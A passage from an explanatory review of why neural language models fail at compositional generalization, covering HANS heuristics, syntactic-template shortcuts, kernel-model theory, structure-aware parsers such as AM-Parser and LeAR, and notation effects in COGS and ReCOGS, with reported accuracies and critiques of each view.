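BERT's score of zero on swapped subjects and objects is odd because it had done well in an earlier study of subject–verb agreement, which requires telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT probably had the information but that training on MNLI did little to make the model use it. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, most of the models did very well on HANS, which shows that the same architectures could learn to avoid the heuristics, at least for the sentence types they were trained on.

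McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with some sentence types left out of the added pairs. BERT did well on some of the omitted types, including sentences that begin with adverbs such as "certainly" or "probably", but scored 0% on passive premises that do imply the hypothesis. The added pairs still included many passive premises that do not imply the hypothesis, so BERT may have learned another shortcut, that a passive premise never implies the hypothesis.

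### HANS since 2019

*UNMASK* (2026) again found this weakness in BERT, which scored 84.6% on MNLI after ordinary training but only 9.5% on the HANS pairs in which shared words wrongly suggest entailment. A method that searches for likely shortcuts and discounts them during training raised accuracy on those pairs to 54.3%, though results varied widely across the three runs.

Larger models do better, but after fine-tuning they can still do much worse on pairs where the heuristics fail than on pairs where they work. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) on a small part of MNLI. Both models scored at least 92% on MNLI and at least 99% on the HANS pairs where the heuristics work. On the pairs where the heuristics fail, Llama scored 39.2% and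 Qwen 45.1%, well above BERT's scores but below chance.

Researchers can also test models without fine-tuning, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues did this in *Lost in Inference* (2024), with Llama 3.1 and Mistral models of up to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on HANS was poor with no examples, rose sharply with even one, and was higher for larger models. They found almost no HANS sentences in the pretraining data they checked, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the improvement. Small models still perform poorly. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3%, barely above chance. Amplifying some of the attention components that link a phrase to a gap elsewhere in the sentence raised its score to 54.9%.

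*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) introduced Shortcut Suite, a successor to HANS that keeps its three heuristics and adds shortcuts based on negation, position and style. Another test for shortcuts is to delete words a model should need. When *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed all the nouns from MNLI, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy. GPT-4o kept 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. On RTE, an older inference test, the order partly reversed, with GPT-4o keeping 48% and RoBERTa 19%. These figures are ambiguous because a model could answer without nouns by using cues in the remaining words, making a sensible guess, or recalling a public test item.

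### Sentence patterns as cues to a topic

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortcut in newer models that relies on sentence structure itself. It involves syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that occur often in training data. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If questions with this template are nearly always about geography, a model could learn to treat the template as a sign of the topic. In the paper's opening example, a model answers "France" even to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has roughly the same template.

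To test this under controlled conditions, Shaib and colleagues took pairs of related names from a database derived from Wikipedia, such as a place and its country. Each type of relation got a template of its own. The wording was deliberately vague, so that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country, and only the template indicated which relation was meant. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of one, seven and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 sentences like this. Then they broke the pairing, for example by putting a place and its country into the template for musical or literary genres. The largest model gave the correct second name this often:

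| Wording of the prompt | Usual template for the topic (%) | Template from another topic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 93 | 56 |
| Random words of the same word classes | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84 | 50 |

The smaller models' scores dropped by a similar amount with the original wording, from 93% to 42% and from 92% to 51%. Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the template suited the topic, so the models relied little on what those words meant.

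However, the models relied on more than the template. Accuracy fell to 13% on random words with the right word classes, so the nonsense question about Paris is not typical of how these models behaved. The models also did much better on paraphrases from the right topic, even though these had a different structure, so they must also have linked something else about the wording to the topic.

The evidence from off-the-shelf models is weaker. Shaib and colleagues tested them on two tasks from a public collection of instructions, one about the sentiment of tweets and one about inference. They could not see which templates a model had learned to link to which items, so they counted a pairing as familiar if the model got the item right with that template, and as unfamiliar otherwise. After they replaced words in the templates with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69% on the tweets with familiar pairings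 and 36% with unfamiliar ones, while OLMo-2-7B scored 85% and 48%. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with both. Its scores on the inference task were also close, at 84% and 81%, while GPT-4o scored 44% and 21%. Llama 4's results varied more with other changes of wording, and Shaib and colleagues think it may have memorised the items.

Some of the drop follows from how Shaib and colleagues sorted the pairings. If a template is hard for any reason, the model will tend to fail with it, and the template will then count as unfamiliar. A version with synonyms will probably be hard too, whether or not the model has learned a shortcut. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm training on these tasks only for OLMo-2. They did not test reasoning models.

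### Why training settles on one rule

None of these results explains why a network learns one rule when another fits the data equally well. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) work out an answer for kernel models in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* A kernel model converts each input into a fixed set of features and learns only how much weight to give each one. Neural networks behave roughly like this under some conditions, such as when they are very wide.

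In their theory, an input consists of components, such as a shape and a colour, and two inputs are similar to the extent that they share components. For inputs with two components, `a` and `b`, they prove that the model's output always has this form:

```
Pair seen in training:   f(a, b) = f1(a) + f2(b) + f12(a, b)
New pair:                f(a, b) = f1(a) + f2(b)
```

`f12` is a value the model stores for one particular pair, and it lets the model fit any training set. A new pair has no stored value, so the model can only add up what it has learned about the two components. With more than two components, the model can also use any smaller combinations of them that it saw in training.

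A model can get the wrong answer even when adding up the components would give the right one. Suppose it has to learn addition from symbols whose values it isn't given, and every training pair includes a zero. The training data contain (3, 0) and (0, 3) but not (3, 3). Many sets of weights fit these data, and gradient descent, the standard training method, finds the set whose squares have the smallest sum. This spreads the answer over all the available features. If the model represents each number with strength 0.4 and the pair with strength 0.2, two thirds of the answer to (3, 0) will come from the 3 and one third from the stored pair. Each 3 then contributes only 2, so the model answers 4 for (3, 3) instead of 6.

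Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. In general, the model multiplies the correct sum by

```
m = p·S / (1 + (p − 2)·S)
```

where `S` is the strength of a single component and `p` is the number of values that appear with every possible partner in training. With `S` at 0.4, raising `p` from one to four brings `m` from 0.67 to 0.89. Seeing more combinations therefore reduces the error.

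The other failure Lippl and Stachenfeld describe, shortcut bias, is closer to the grammatical examples. In their task, each input has two features and a context. Each feature points to category 1 or 2, and the context determines which feature counts. The training set leaves out every case in which feature 1 points to category 2 and feature 2 points to category 1. In the remaining cases, answering "category 1" in context 1 and "category 2" in context 2 is right two thirds of the time. Some models learn this rule and memorise the exceptions, so they fit the training data perfectly but get every missing case wrong. Other models trained on the same data get all the missing cases right. The outcome depends on how strongly a model represents the context alone compared with combinations of the context and a feature. When Lippl and Stachenfeld left out fewer cases, the context predicted only 9/16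 of the training answers, and most models learned the intended rule.

Image networks trained on versions of these tasks mostly behaved as the theory predicts. They underestimated new sums and scored below chance on the context task when the whole group of cases was missing. By analogy, models trained on COGS should be very likely to rely on the nearest noun, because it identifies the subject in every training sentence. The analogy is limited because the theory assumes a fixed number of components, whereas sentences vary in length and contain phrases inside phrases. Lippl and Stachenfeld also did not test the theory on language models.

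Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 200 examples that fit two rules equally well, because the answer was always both the first number plus two and the second number minus two. On new inputs where the rules disagree, the model followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%. They then changed the training objective to reward the right answer after a statement of which number mattered and penalise the same answer after a statement that the other number mattered. The model then followed the intended rule at least 96% of the time, even though the test prompts contained neither statement. The examples alone therefore did not determine which rule it learned. The same method had a much smaller effect on HANS, where Llama's score on the difficult pairs rose from 39.2% to 47.5%.

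Geirhos and colleagues list four things that influence which rule is easiest for a network to learn: its architecture, training data, objective and optimisation method. The usual classification objective puts little pressure on a network to keep learning once it has found a simple cue that works, and the usual optimisation methods favour simple functions. The architecture affects which functions are simple. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have used location to tell the stars from the moons.

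### Whether a shortcut explains the failure

Calling a learned rule a shortcut explains little by itself. By definition, a shortcut fails on data that differ from the training set, so saying that a model failed because it learned one is nearly circular. The claim becomes informative when researchers specify the rule and use it to predict particular mistakes. HANS meets this standard well because McCoy and colleagues chose the heuristics before they tested the models. The rules for SLOG and COGS meet it less well because, although they describe many of the errors, researchers derived them from those errors.

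The view can also be hard to disprove. SLOG's standalone phrases, such as "the cat on the table", should have kept networks from learning that modifiers always come late, but T5 still failed on modified subjects. A defender of the view can reply that these phrases contain no verb and so don't discourage the nearest-noun rule. The reply is reasonable, but if every failed repair can be blamed on another shortcut, no result could count against the view. A fairer test would add sentences that contradict one rule and check whether the mistakes due to that rule disappear while others remain.

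The bigger difficulty for this view is that other systems learned from the same sentences and made these mistakes much less often. LeAR and AM-Parser also had no modified subjects in their COGS training data, yet they got most of the test sentences with modified subjects right. In the HANS experiments, the model that received syntactic trees did markedly better on the subsequence and constituent pairs than the LSTM and the model that ignored word order, though it also did poorly overall. The shortcut fit the training data for all these systems, so the data cannot be the only reason that some of them learned it.

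## The view that models need a built-in bias towards hierarchical structure

Some researchers trace the failure to the design of sequence-to-sequence models. That design does not favour rules about constituents over rules about word order, so they think developers must build in this preference, called a structural bias.

Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, argue for this view by comparing two kinds of system. They collected COGS scores for seven published sequence-to-sequence models and for BART. Every model for which they had separate figures scored 0% on modified subjects. AM-Parser and LeAR, which both compose a sentence's meaning step by step over a tree, scored 78% and 93% on the same test.

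AM-Parser has about as many trainable parameters as Kim and Linzen's networks, so size does not explain the difference. Pretraining does not fully explain it either, because a version of AM-Parser that learned everything from the standard COGS training set still averaged 74.6% on the three structural tests. Weißenhorn and colleagues admit that claims about whole classes of model need care, but they consider the failure of so many attempts on the same tests strong evidence. Yao and Koller add that experiments on a limited number of models can support such a claim but never prove it.

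### How AM-Parser builds a meaning

AM-Parser represents a logical form as a graph, with a node for each thing or event and arrows for the relations between them. In the graph for "The cake on the table burned", an arrow labelled "theme" runs from "burn" to "cake", while "on" has one arrow to "cake" and another to "table". The parser builds this graph in three steps.

First, a neural network gives each word a small piece of graph, called a supertag. The piece for "burned" is a "burn" node whose theme arrow points to an empty slot. The piece for "on" has two empty slots, one for the noun it modifies and one for the noun that follows. The piece for "cake" is a single node with no slots. Each piece has a type that records which slots are still empty.

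Second, the network scores possible links between pairs of words, and a search procedure looks for the tree with the best total score. Each link in the tree is an instruction to combine two pieces with one of two operations, "apply" or "modify", which give the parser its name.

Third, a fixed procedure carries out the instructions. Leaving out the articles, they are:

```
1. apply    "table" fills a slot of "on"
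2. modify   "on the table" attaches to "cake"
3. apply    "cake" fills the theme slot of "burn"
```

Modifying "cake" doesn't change its type. With or without a modifier, "cake" is a node with no open slots, so it fits the slot in "burn". The parser therefore needs no special operation for modified subjects.

The types also explain why AM-Parser finds some structures easier than others. A verb like "said" has one slot for a clause, so there is only one place for the clause to go, and every version of the parser scored 100% on nested clauses. A noun, by contrast, can take any number of modifiers. In "the ball in the bottle on the table", the operations allow "on the table" to attach to either noun, but COGS always attaches it to the nearer one. Weißenhorn and colleagues therefore gave the network an extra input, the distance between the two words it was considering linking. They tested the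 parser with and without this feature, and with and without word representations from BERT:

| Training examples | BERT | Distance feature | Modifier on subject | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,155 | no | no | 38.1 | 100 | 60.5 |
| 24,155 | no | yes | 26.1 | 100 | 97.6 |
| 24,155 | yes | no | 59.0 | 100 | 36.3 |
| 24,155 | yes | yes | 71.5 | 100 | 97.3 |
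| 39,500 | yes | no | 49.1 | 100 | 41.5 |
| 39,500 | yes | yes | 77.7 | 100 | 98.6 |

The distance feature nearly solved nested prepositional phrases. For modified subjects, it lowered the score without BERT but raised it with BERT. These scores also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 41 points in one case. The 78% usually cited for AM-Parser is therefore its best result, and it depends on BERT, the distance feature and the larger training set. The larger set mainly helped the parser choose the right words. With the smaller set, it often built the right structure but put the wrong word in it, such as "Emma" for "Charlie".

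Only the third step is fixed. The operations make the right analysis available, but the network still has to select it. On "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", AM-Parser's typical mistake was to take the same nearest-noun shortcut and make the house the one who screamed.

### LeAR and trees without examples

LeAR, which Liu, An and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Algebraic Recombination for Compositional Generalization*, has to learn to build its own trees. It starts with the individual words, scores every pair of neighbours and merges the highest-scoring pair, then repeats this until the whole sentence is one unit. A six-word sentence takes five merges.

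After some merges, LeAR labels the new phrase with one of a small number of symbols (two for COGS) and passes only the symbol up the tree. If "the cake" and "the cake on the table" get the same symbol, later merges cannot treat them differently. A second component then assigns each labelled phrase an operation on meanings, chosen from a list that the designers supply. The choice depends only on what is inside the phrase.

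The design follows a formal statement of compositionality:

```
m(f(e1, ..., ek)) = g(m(e1), ..., m(ek))
```

Here `m` gives the meaning of an expression, `f` is a way of joining expressions and `g` is the corresponding way of combining their meanings. For the equation to hold, every way of joining expressions must have a matching operation on meanings that works the same way for all expressions.

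LeAR learns by trial and error. It generates a tree and a set of operations, computes the resulting logical form and receives a reward that depends on how much of it is correct. Liu and colleagues found that it was 97.7% accurate overall on COGS. Accuracy fell to 94.5% without the symbols and to 94.0% when the system could use context from outside the phrase. It fell furthest, to 80.7%, when they replaced the component that builds representations up the tree. These figures are averages over all 21 tests, so they don't isolate the effect on new sentence structures.

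LeAR also has a slightly easier task than the other systems. Weißenhorn and colleagues inspected its code and found that it ignores the difference between "the" and "a".

### Deriving the new sentence with directed categories

Combinatory categorial grammar, developed by the linguist Mark Steedman, makes it especially easy to see why a modified subject needs no new rule. It has a few basic categories, such as NP for a noun phrase and S for a sentence, and builds the others from them with slashes that show direction. A word or phrase of category X/Y combines with a Y on its right to form an X, and one of category X\Y combines with a Y on its left to form an X. "Burned" is S\NP because it needs a noun phrase on its left to form a sentence. "On the table" is NP\NP because it combines with a noun phrase on its left to form another noun phrase, which can then be the subject of "burned".

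```
Test:       the cake   on            the table   burned
            NP         (NP\NP)/NP    NP          S\NP

1. on + the table                    (NP\NP)/NP + NP  →  NP\NP
2. the cake + on the table           NP + NP\NP       →  NP
3. the cake on the table + burned    NP + S\NP        →  S

Training:   Noah   ate          the cake   on            the plate
            NP     (S\NP)/NP    NP         (NP\NP)/NP    NP

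1. on + the plate                    (NP\NP)/NP + NP  →  NP\NP
2. the cake + on the plate           NP + NP\NP       →  NP
3. ate + the cake on the plate       (S\NP)/NP + NP   →  S\NP
4. Noah + ate the cake on the plate  NP + S\NP        →  S
```

The training and test sentences have the same first two steps and the same last step. A learner that has mastered the training sentence therefore already has every category and rule it needs for the test sentence. After step 2, "the cake on the table" is an NP, and the rule that joins it to "burned" does not depend on how the NP was built.

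The bias comes partly from having no separate category for object noun phrases, which makes it impossible to state the narrower rule that only objects can have modifiers. The grammar that generated COGS does have such categories, such as `NP_animate_dobj_noPP` for an animate direct object without a prepositional phrase, and a learner that used them could easily acquire the narrower rule. Yao and Koller merged these labels into plain NP for their tree-writing task, but BART still got no modified subjects right, so simpler labels are not enough.

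The derivation also assumes that each word already has the right category. *Disambiguation of Super Parts of Speech (or Supertags)* calls choosing the categories "almost parsing", because once they are right, a parser only has to join them. Choosing them correctly itself requires generalisation, and T5 failed at this when it labelled "on" as a verb.

### Where AM-Parser fails on SLOG

One of the two SLOG tests that AM-Parser failed completely uses questions such as "What did Ava say that the cat saw?" In AM-Parser's tree for this sentence, the link between "what" and "saw" would have to cross the link to the main verb, "say". Li and colleagues used a search procedure that considers only trees without crossing links, so it could not find the correct tree. A procedure that allows crossing links got 36% of these questions right but did worse on most other tests. LeAR's trees have the same restriction,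 and Li and colleagues expect LeAR to have similar trouble.

Rare supertags cause a different problem. To parse "What did Emma sell to Liam?", AM-Parser needed a supertag for "sell" whose first slot is for the theme. The training data included that supertag, but the parser used a much more common one and so represented Emma as the thing sold. Li and colleagues give the same explanation for the parser's 0% score on relative clauses like "the cat that Emma gave a cake to".

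AM-Parser can't produce a supertag it never saw, except by putting a new word into a familiar supertag. *Dynamic ordering in sequence generation in Transformers* (2026) notes that taggers traditionally treat each category as a single label and ignore its internal structure, so they can't predict unseen categories. Other systems can build unseen categories from parts. Prange, Schneider and Srikumar (2020), in *Supertagging the Long Tail with Tree-Structured Decoding of Complex Categories*, describe a tagger that recovers many rare categories and even produces some absent from its training data.

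Petit, Corro and Yvon (2023), in *Structural generalization in COGS*, apply a similar idea to the subject-modifier test. Their supertags have two halves, one for how a word is used and one for the arguments it takes. In "Noah ate the cake on the plate", "cake" is a theme that takes an "on" argument. In "A cat on a mat ate a fish", "cat" is an agent that takes an "on" argument. This combination is new because only objects have modifiers in training, but each half is familiar. Petit and colleagues add every pairing of known halves to the possible supertags. They also require each role to be filled exactly as often as it is needed, so if one verb needs a theme, exactly one word must be a theme. This guarantees that the pieces can fit together, though not that the result is correct. They report significantly better results on the structural tests in COGS.

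AM-Parser's operations also ignore direction. Its designers made them for graphs of meaning in which word order plays no role, so "apply" works the same way whether the argument is left or right of the verb. The network has to learn that distinction from the training sentences. Wei argues that this is why AM-Parser got only 57.6% of modified subjects right on SLOG, and sees the distance feature as a patch for the missing information. The argument is plausible, but the feature did not consistently help with modified subjects on COGS, and Petit and colleagues' supertags also ignore direction.

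### Learned rules and fixed rules

Wei's two systems make a useful comparison because they have so much in common. Both start with BERT and keep its parameters fixed. Both discard articles and other function words, then reduce BERT's representation of each remaining word to one of 32 codes. They use almost the same set of directed types and differ mainly in how they combine them.

Wei's April system learns how to combine types. It stores a list of numbers at each word's position. In each of up to 60 rounds, the same small network updates every list using only that list and those of its immediate neighbours. A final layer then outputs a type at each position. Nobody writes combination rules for this network, but its training targets come from a procedure that merges hand-designed types according to hand-written rules, so it learns to imitate an existing grammar rather than having to discover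 one.

The July system has about 30,000 trainable parameters and learns only to assign types. CKY, a standard parsing method, then uses 37 fixed rules to combine neighbouring phrases into longer and longer ones. When a verb combines with a noun phrase, the rule also specifies the relation between them. For example, a noun phrase to the right of a transitive verb becomes its theme, and one to the left becomes its agent.

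Some of the results were very different:

| SLOG test | AM-Parser | Learned rules | Fixed rules, BERT | Fixed rules, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase on subject | 57.6 | 0.0 | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| Relative clause on subject | 55.8 | 4.7 | 61.9 | 52.0 |
| Nested clauses, depth 3 | 100 | 100 | 18.8 | 81.9 |
| Nested clauses, depths 5 to 12 | 100 | 100 | 17.7 | 64.8 |
| Relative clause with a recipient gap | 0.0 | 100 | 96.9 | 97.8 |
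| Question about an embedded clause | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.4 | 84.7 |
| All 17 tests | 70.8 | 67.3 | 75.9 | 90.7 |

DeBERTa is a newer pretrained encoder, used here in its large version. With BERT, fixing the rules raised accuracy on prepositional phrases in the subject from 0% to 92.8%, which is good evidence for a structural bias. The system with learned rules had nearly the same types but still did not apply its rule for modifiers to subjects, so a suitable set of types does not provide this bias by itself.

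On nested clauses, however, the system with learned rules was perfect, while the one with fixed rules usually failed, with some runs close to 0% and others close to 100%. The fixed rules can combine clauses to any depth, but only if the network assigns the right types to the words. They therefore protect against mistakes in combining types, but not in assigning them.

### All or nothing

The learned rules failed in an unusually regular way. The April system scored 41.4% on the 1,000 questions that contain a modified noun phrase. Wei divided these questions into ten patterns according to what the question asks about, whether the verb is active or passive, and whether there is a relative clause. The system got every question right in six of the patterns and every question wrong in the other four. For example, it could handle "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?" but not "What did a mouse award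 to a girl?"

Similarly, the 4.7% score on subjects with relative clauses reflects 47 sentences in patterns that the system always got right and 953 in patterns that it always got wrong. An intermediate score on SLOG may therefore combine complete success on some patterns with complete failure on others. Other systems may be less consistent, and T5's errors in the previous tests looked more like tendencies than complete failures on particular patterns.

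Wei's explanation for the pattern relies on a mistake about the training data. When a question asks about an object, the verb's type changes because the object no longer follows it. Wei says the system never saw this happen, based on the mistaken claim that the training set has no "wh-" questions or relative clauses. But Wei reports training on 32,755 examples, which is the size of the SLOG training set, which contains such sentences, and not of the smaller COGS set. The system also correctly predicts the special type for "that" in a relative clause, which it could hardly have learned without examples.

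A narrower explanation may still hold. The system may have learned the change of type only for the verbs it saw in questions. The training questions use simple transitive verbs, while many of the failures involve verbs with two objects, such as "give" and "award".

Wei's explanation for the failure on modified subjects, that modifiers in the training data always come to the right of the verb, has a similar problem. This is true of prepositional phrases, but the training set includes "Eva saw the cat that the horse that the dog liked chased", where "the horse that the dog liked" is the subject of "chased". The training set has no modified subjects of main verbs. The system seems to have learned to combine modified subjects with verbs in relative clauses but not in main clauses.

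### Whether direction explains the improvement

Wei attributes the July system's advantage over AM-Parser to its directed types. The July system with BERT beat AM-Parser on all five SLOG tests in which a modifier or gap moves to a new position, by an average of 29.9 points. It did worse on all six tests of recursion depth, where direction should not matter, by an average of 31.9 points, so a general improvement would not explain its gains on the other five.

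However, these averages depend heavily on a few tests. About two thirds of the total gain on the five position tests comes from relative clauses with a recipient gap, where AM-Parser scored 0%. Without this test, the average gain is 13 points. Li and colleagues attribute AM-Parser's failure on it to rare supertags, not to missing direction. The gains of 6 points for relative clauses on subjects and 4 points for those on indirect objects are smaller than the variation between runs. The 35-point gain for prepositional phrases on subjects is the most convincing evidence for Wei's view.

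The two systems also differ in other ways. AM-Parser uses about 50 types and a network that scores links, while Wei's system has 26 types and no such network, and they are trained differently. One of Wei's types exists specifically for relative clauses with a recipient gap. Wei's scoring compares only the relations between words, and the system discards articles, so it can't confuse "the" with "a". AM-Parser's score counts such errors, although they are probably rare. Wei acknowledges most of the design differences and explains that a direct test is impossible within this system, because removing direction from the types would also remove the system's way of telling agents from themes.

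The 90.7% with DeBERTa is no better as a test of direction, because nobody ran AM-Parser with the same encoder. It also isn't typical of larger encoders. Wei tried eight other encoders, and their overall scores ranged from 69.8% to 79.9%. Two large encoders did worse than their smaller versions. The pretraining data for all of these encoders, like Llama 2's, probably also contained many modified subjects.

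### The objection that the designers supplied the answer

The most common objection to this research is that its systems are given, rather than learn, the abilities that the tests are meant to measure. If designers supply a rule that lets any noun phrase take a modifier, it is unsurprising that the system can interpret modified subjects. The assumptions also match the tests unusually well. LeAR is built on the assumption that the language has a context-free grammar, in which a phrase's label alone determines where it can go, and a grammar of this kind generated COGS. Of Wei's 37 rules, 19 are for relative clauses and questions, the structures that SLOG added.

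Fixed rules can also restrict what a system can learn. AM-Parser scored 0% on questions about embedded clauses because of a restriction on its trees, which no amount of additional training data would have removed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that experts have to redesign LeAR's operations for each new task. LeAR also requires each part of a meaning to correspond to some stretch of the sentence. This works for COGS, but in other cases a single word can correspond to two parts of a meaning, as "brother" does to "sibling" and "male".

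The term "structure-aware" can make the evidence look more uniform than it is. Yao and Koller apply it to any model designed with linguistic knowledge beyond the fact that a sentence is a sequence of tokens. This includes the lookup table that beat BART and T5 at naming parts of speech. The table doesn't represent hierarchy, and its only constraint is that each word gets exactly one tag. Its success supports the claim that models benefit from constraints that suit the task, which is weaker than the claim that they need a bias towards hierarchical structure.

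Defenders of this view can reply that every learner has biases. A Transformer's design also favours some rules over others, even if its designers did not have grammar in mind. Defenders can also say that building in a general rule for combining phrases does not give a system the answers to test questions. AM-Parser and Wei's systems still have to learn what words mean and which types to give them, and they make many mistakes.

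The criticism that such systems work only on artificial sentences applies less to AM-Parser than to the others. Its developers designed it for annotated collections of ordinary text, and it was already accurate on them before anyone tried it on COGS. *Compositional generalization with a broad-coverage semantic parser* (Weißenhorn, Donatelli and Koller, 2022) describes it as the first parser to achieve high accuracy on both ordinary text and COGS. In a review of the field, Donatelli and Koller conclude that a parser must be designed around compositionality to combine broad coverage with the right generalisations from limited data. There is less evidence of this kind for LeAR, but it works on more than one task. On CFQ, a set of questions paired with database queries, it scored 90.9%, compared with 40.9% for a T5 model with 11 billion parameters.

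These replies show that a built-in bias can help and that systems with one can work beyond toy problems. They do not show that the bias is necessary, although the title of Weißenhorn and colleagues' paper claims it is. BART failed on COGS, but a slightly modified version set a new record for parsing ordinary sentences into graphs of their meaning. Weißenhorn and colleagues suggest that ordinary text may contain enough variety for such models to learn about structure, whereas COGS does not. If so, a built-in bias matters most when training data are scarce or lack variety, and a network might acquire a similar bias through training.

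## The view that the tests create much of the failure

Wu and colleagues, who made ReCOGS, think that much of the failure comes from how COGS records meanings. They agree that a competent model should be able to interpret "The cake on the table burned", but they object that COGS tests this only through the logical form the model outputs, and accepts just one of the many logical forms that would express the same meaning.

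The variable numbers are the clearest example. In `cake(x_1)`, the label `x_1` only links this statement to others about the same cake. Replacing `x_1` with `x_46` throughout would not change the meaning, but the output would fail exact match. To find out how much such details matter, Wu and colleagues ran three experiments with small LSTMs and Transformers, trained from scratch with 20 random seeds each.

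### Symbols that carry no information

COGS splits a label such as `x_3` into three tokens: `x`, `_` and `3`. The first two are the same in every label, so in the first experiment Wu and colleagues deleted them from all the logical forms. The Transformer's accuracy then rose on two of the hardest lexical tests. It went from 62% to 81% on sentences whose object was a name that had appeared in training only in isolation, and from 74% to 92% on sentences whose object was a name that had appeared only as a subject.

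Wu and colleagues suggest a simple reason. For "James rolled Paula", the network has to write "Paula" after a comma. In the training outputs, a comma comes before `x` 44,846 times but before "Emma", the most common name, only 4,279 times, which biases the network toward writing `x`. When `x` is removed, the alternatives to a name are separate numbers, none of which is as common as `x` was.

The LSTM's results were less regular. Deleting the brackets as well raised its accuracy from 69% to 88% on isolated names that became subjects, but also deleting the commas lowered it to 65%. None of these deletions changed accuracy on the structural tests much.

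### Numbers that never occurred in training

The second experiment dealt with recursion depth. Deeper sentences are longer, so they need higher variable numbers. If the highest number in the training set is 47, the network never learns a representation for 48 and has only its random starting values. Even a network that processes the nesting correctly could therefore be unable to write the answer.

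To fix this, Wu and colleagues joined pairs of training examples into longer ones. They raised the variable numbers in the second logical form to match the new word positions and connected the two forms with AND. The joined examples contained higher numbers but no deeper nesting. Adding up to 3,072 of them greatly improved both kinds of network on nested clauses and nested prepositional phrases, and both scored well above the best published results of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the failure on these tests was largely due to length.

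Later results suggest that length was only part of the problem. In *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, Bruns (2025) trained Wu and colleagues' Transformer on a revised dataset that includes joined examples. It still got about half the nested sentences wrong, scoring 40% on nested prepositional phrases (up from 8% on the original COGS) and 52% on nested clauses (up from 0.4%). The SLOG results also showed frequent failures on deeply nested sentences whose outputs were a familiar length.

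### Why modifiers had high numbers

The third experiment concerned the subject-modifier test. In COGS, a modified object always comes after a subject, a verb and an article, so its noun is never earlier than position 3. A modified subject can have its noun at position 1. The logical forms below leave out the statements about "the" phrases and shorten the statements about the verbs:

```
Training   Emma ate the cake on the table.
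           eat.agent(...) AND eat.theme(...) AND cake.nmod.on(x_3, x_6)

Test       The cake on the table burned.
           cake.nmod.on(x_1, x_4) AND burn.theme(...)

Fronted    The box in the tent Emma was sold.
           box.nmod.in(x_1, x_4) AND sell.theme(...) AND sell.recipient(...)
```

The test output differs from the training output in two ways that have nothing to do with meaning. The modifier statement contains lower numbers, and it comes before the statements about the verb. Wu and colleagues found that networks trained on the original data never put the modifier statement first.

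The third sentence shows one of their remedies. Moving a modified object to the front gives its modifier the same numbers as in the test sentence, although the subject, Emma, still has no modifier. They did this in 5% of the training examples that contained a prepositional phrase. They also tried inserting one to three "um"s at random, which shifts the numbers of the words that follow.

Another remedy was to add participial phrases, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", to 15% of the training examples. These phrases modified both subjects and objects. In one version they had their own label in the logical form, `acl`, and in an easier version they shared the label `nmod` with prepositional phrases. The table shows accuracy on the subject-modifier test:

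| Training data | LSTM (%) | Transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original COGS | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Some objects moved to the front | 8.1 | 18.6 |
| Objects moved to the front and "um" added | 8.7 | 20.5 |
| Participial phrases with their own label | 54.9 | 24.7 |
| Participial phrases with the shared label | 88.7 | 82.7 |

The result for fronted objects is good evidence that the notation was part of the obstacle, because no subject in that training set had a modifier. Still, the Transformer got four out of five test sentences wrong. Besides changing the numbers, fronting also gives the network examples of modified noun phrases before a verb.

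### Whether participial phrases supply the missing structure

The 82.7% is much harder to attribute to the notation. With the shared label, "a man painting a spaceship" has the same kind of logical form as "a man on a spaceship". COGS treats each word as a single token, so a network trained from scratch gets no information that "painting" is related to "painted". Moisio and colleagues point out that "painting" then behaves like another preposition. The network has been trained on subjects modified by one group of "prepositions" and only has to handle subjects modified by "in", "on" and "beside". This is lexical generalisation, because the training set now contains the structure that the test was supposed to withhold.

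The version with a separate label is a fairer test, but it too puts modifiers on subjects. Moisio and colleagues reasoned that if the position of the modifiers were the obstacle, participial phrases on subjects alone should help as much as participial phrases on both subjects and objects. They trained Transformers on both arrangements:

| Position of participial phrases | Separate label (%) | Shared label (%) |
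|---|---|---|
| Subjects and objects | 32.0 | 83.8 |
| Subjects only | 0.2 | 81.8 |

With a separate label, almost all the benefit disappeared when the phrases occurred only on subjects. Moisio and colleagues attribute this to a network's need to see different kinds of noun phrase in the same positions before it treats them as interchangeable. If participial phrases occur only on subjects and prepositional phrases only on objects, the network has no evidence that the two belong together. In a later experiment with a different logical form, participial phrases on subjects alone raised accuracy slightly, from 1.7% to 6.2%, and adding them to objects raised it to 16.8%. So position seems to matter, but not very much.

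The 0.2% is also hard to reconcile with the simplest shortcut explanation, that the networks treat the noun nearest the verb as its subject. In "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", the nearest noun to "froze" is "spaceship", but the subject is "leaf". Training on sentences like this, which contradict the rule, barely helped with subjects that contain prepositional phrases. Perhaps the networks learned an exception for participial phrases and kept the old rule for everything else.

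### ReCOGS and the errors that remain

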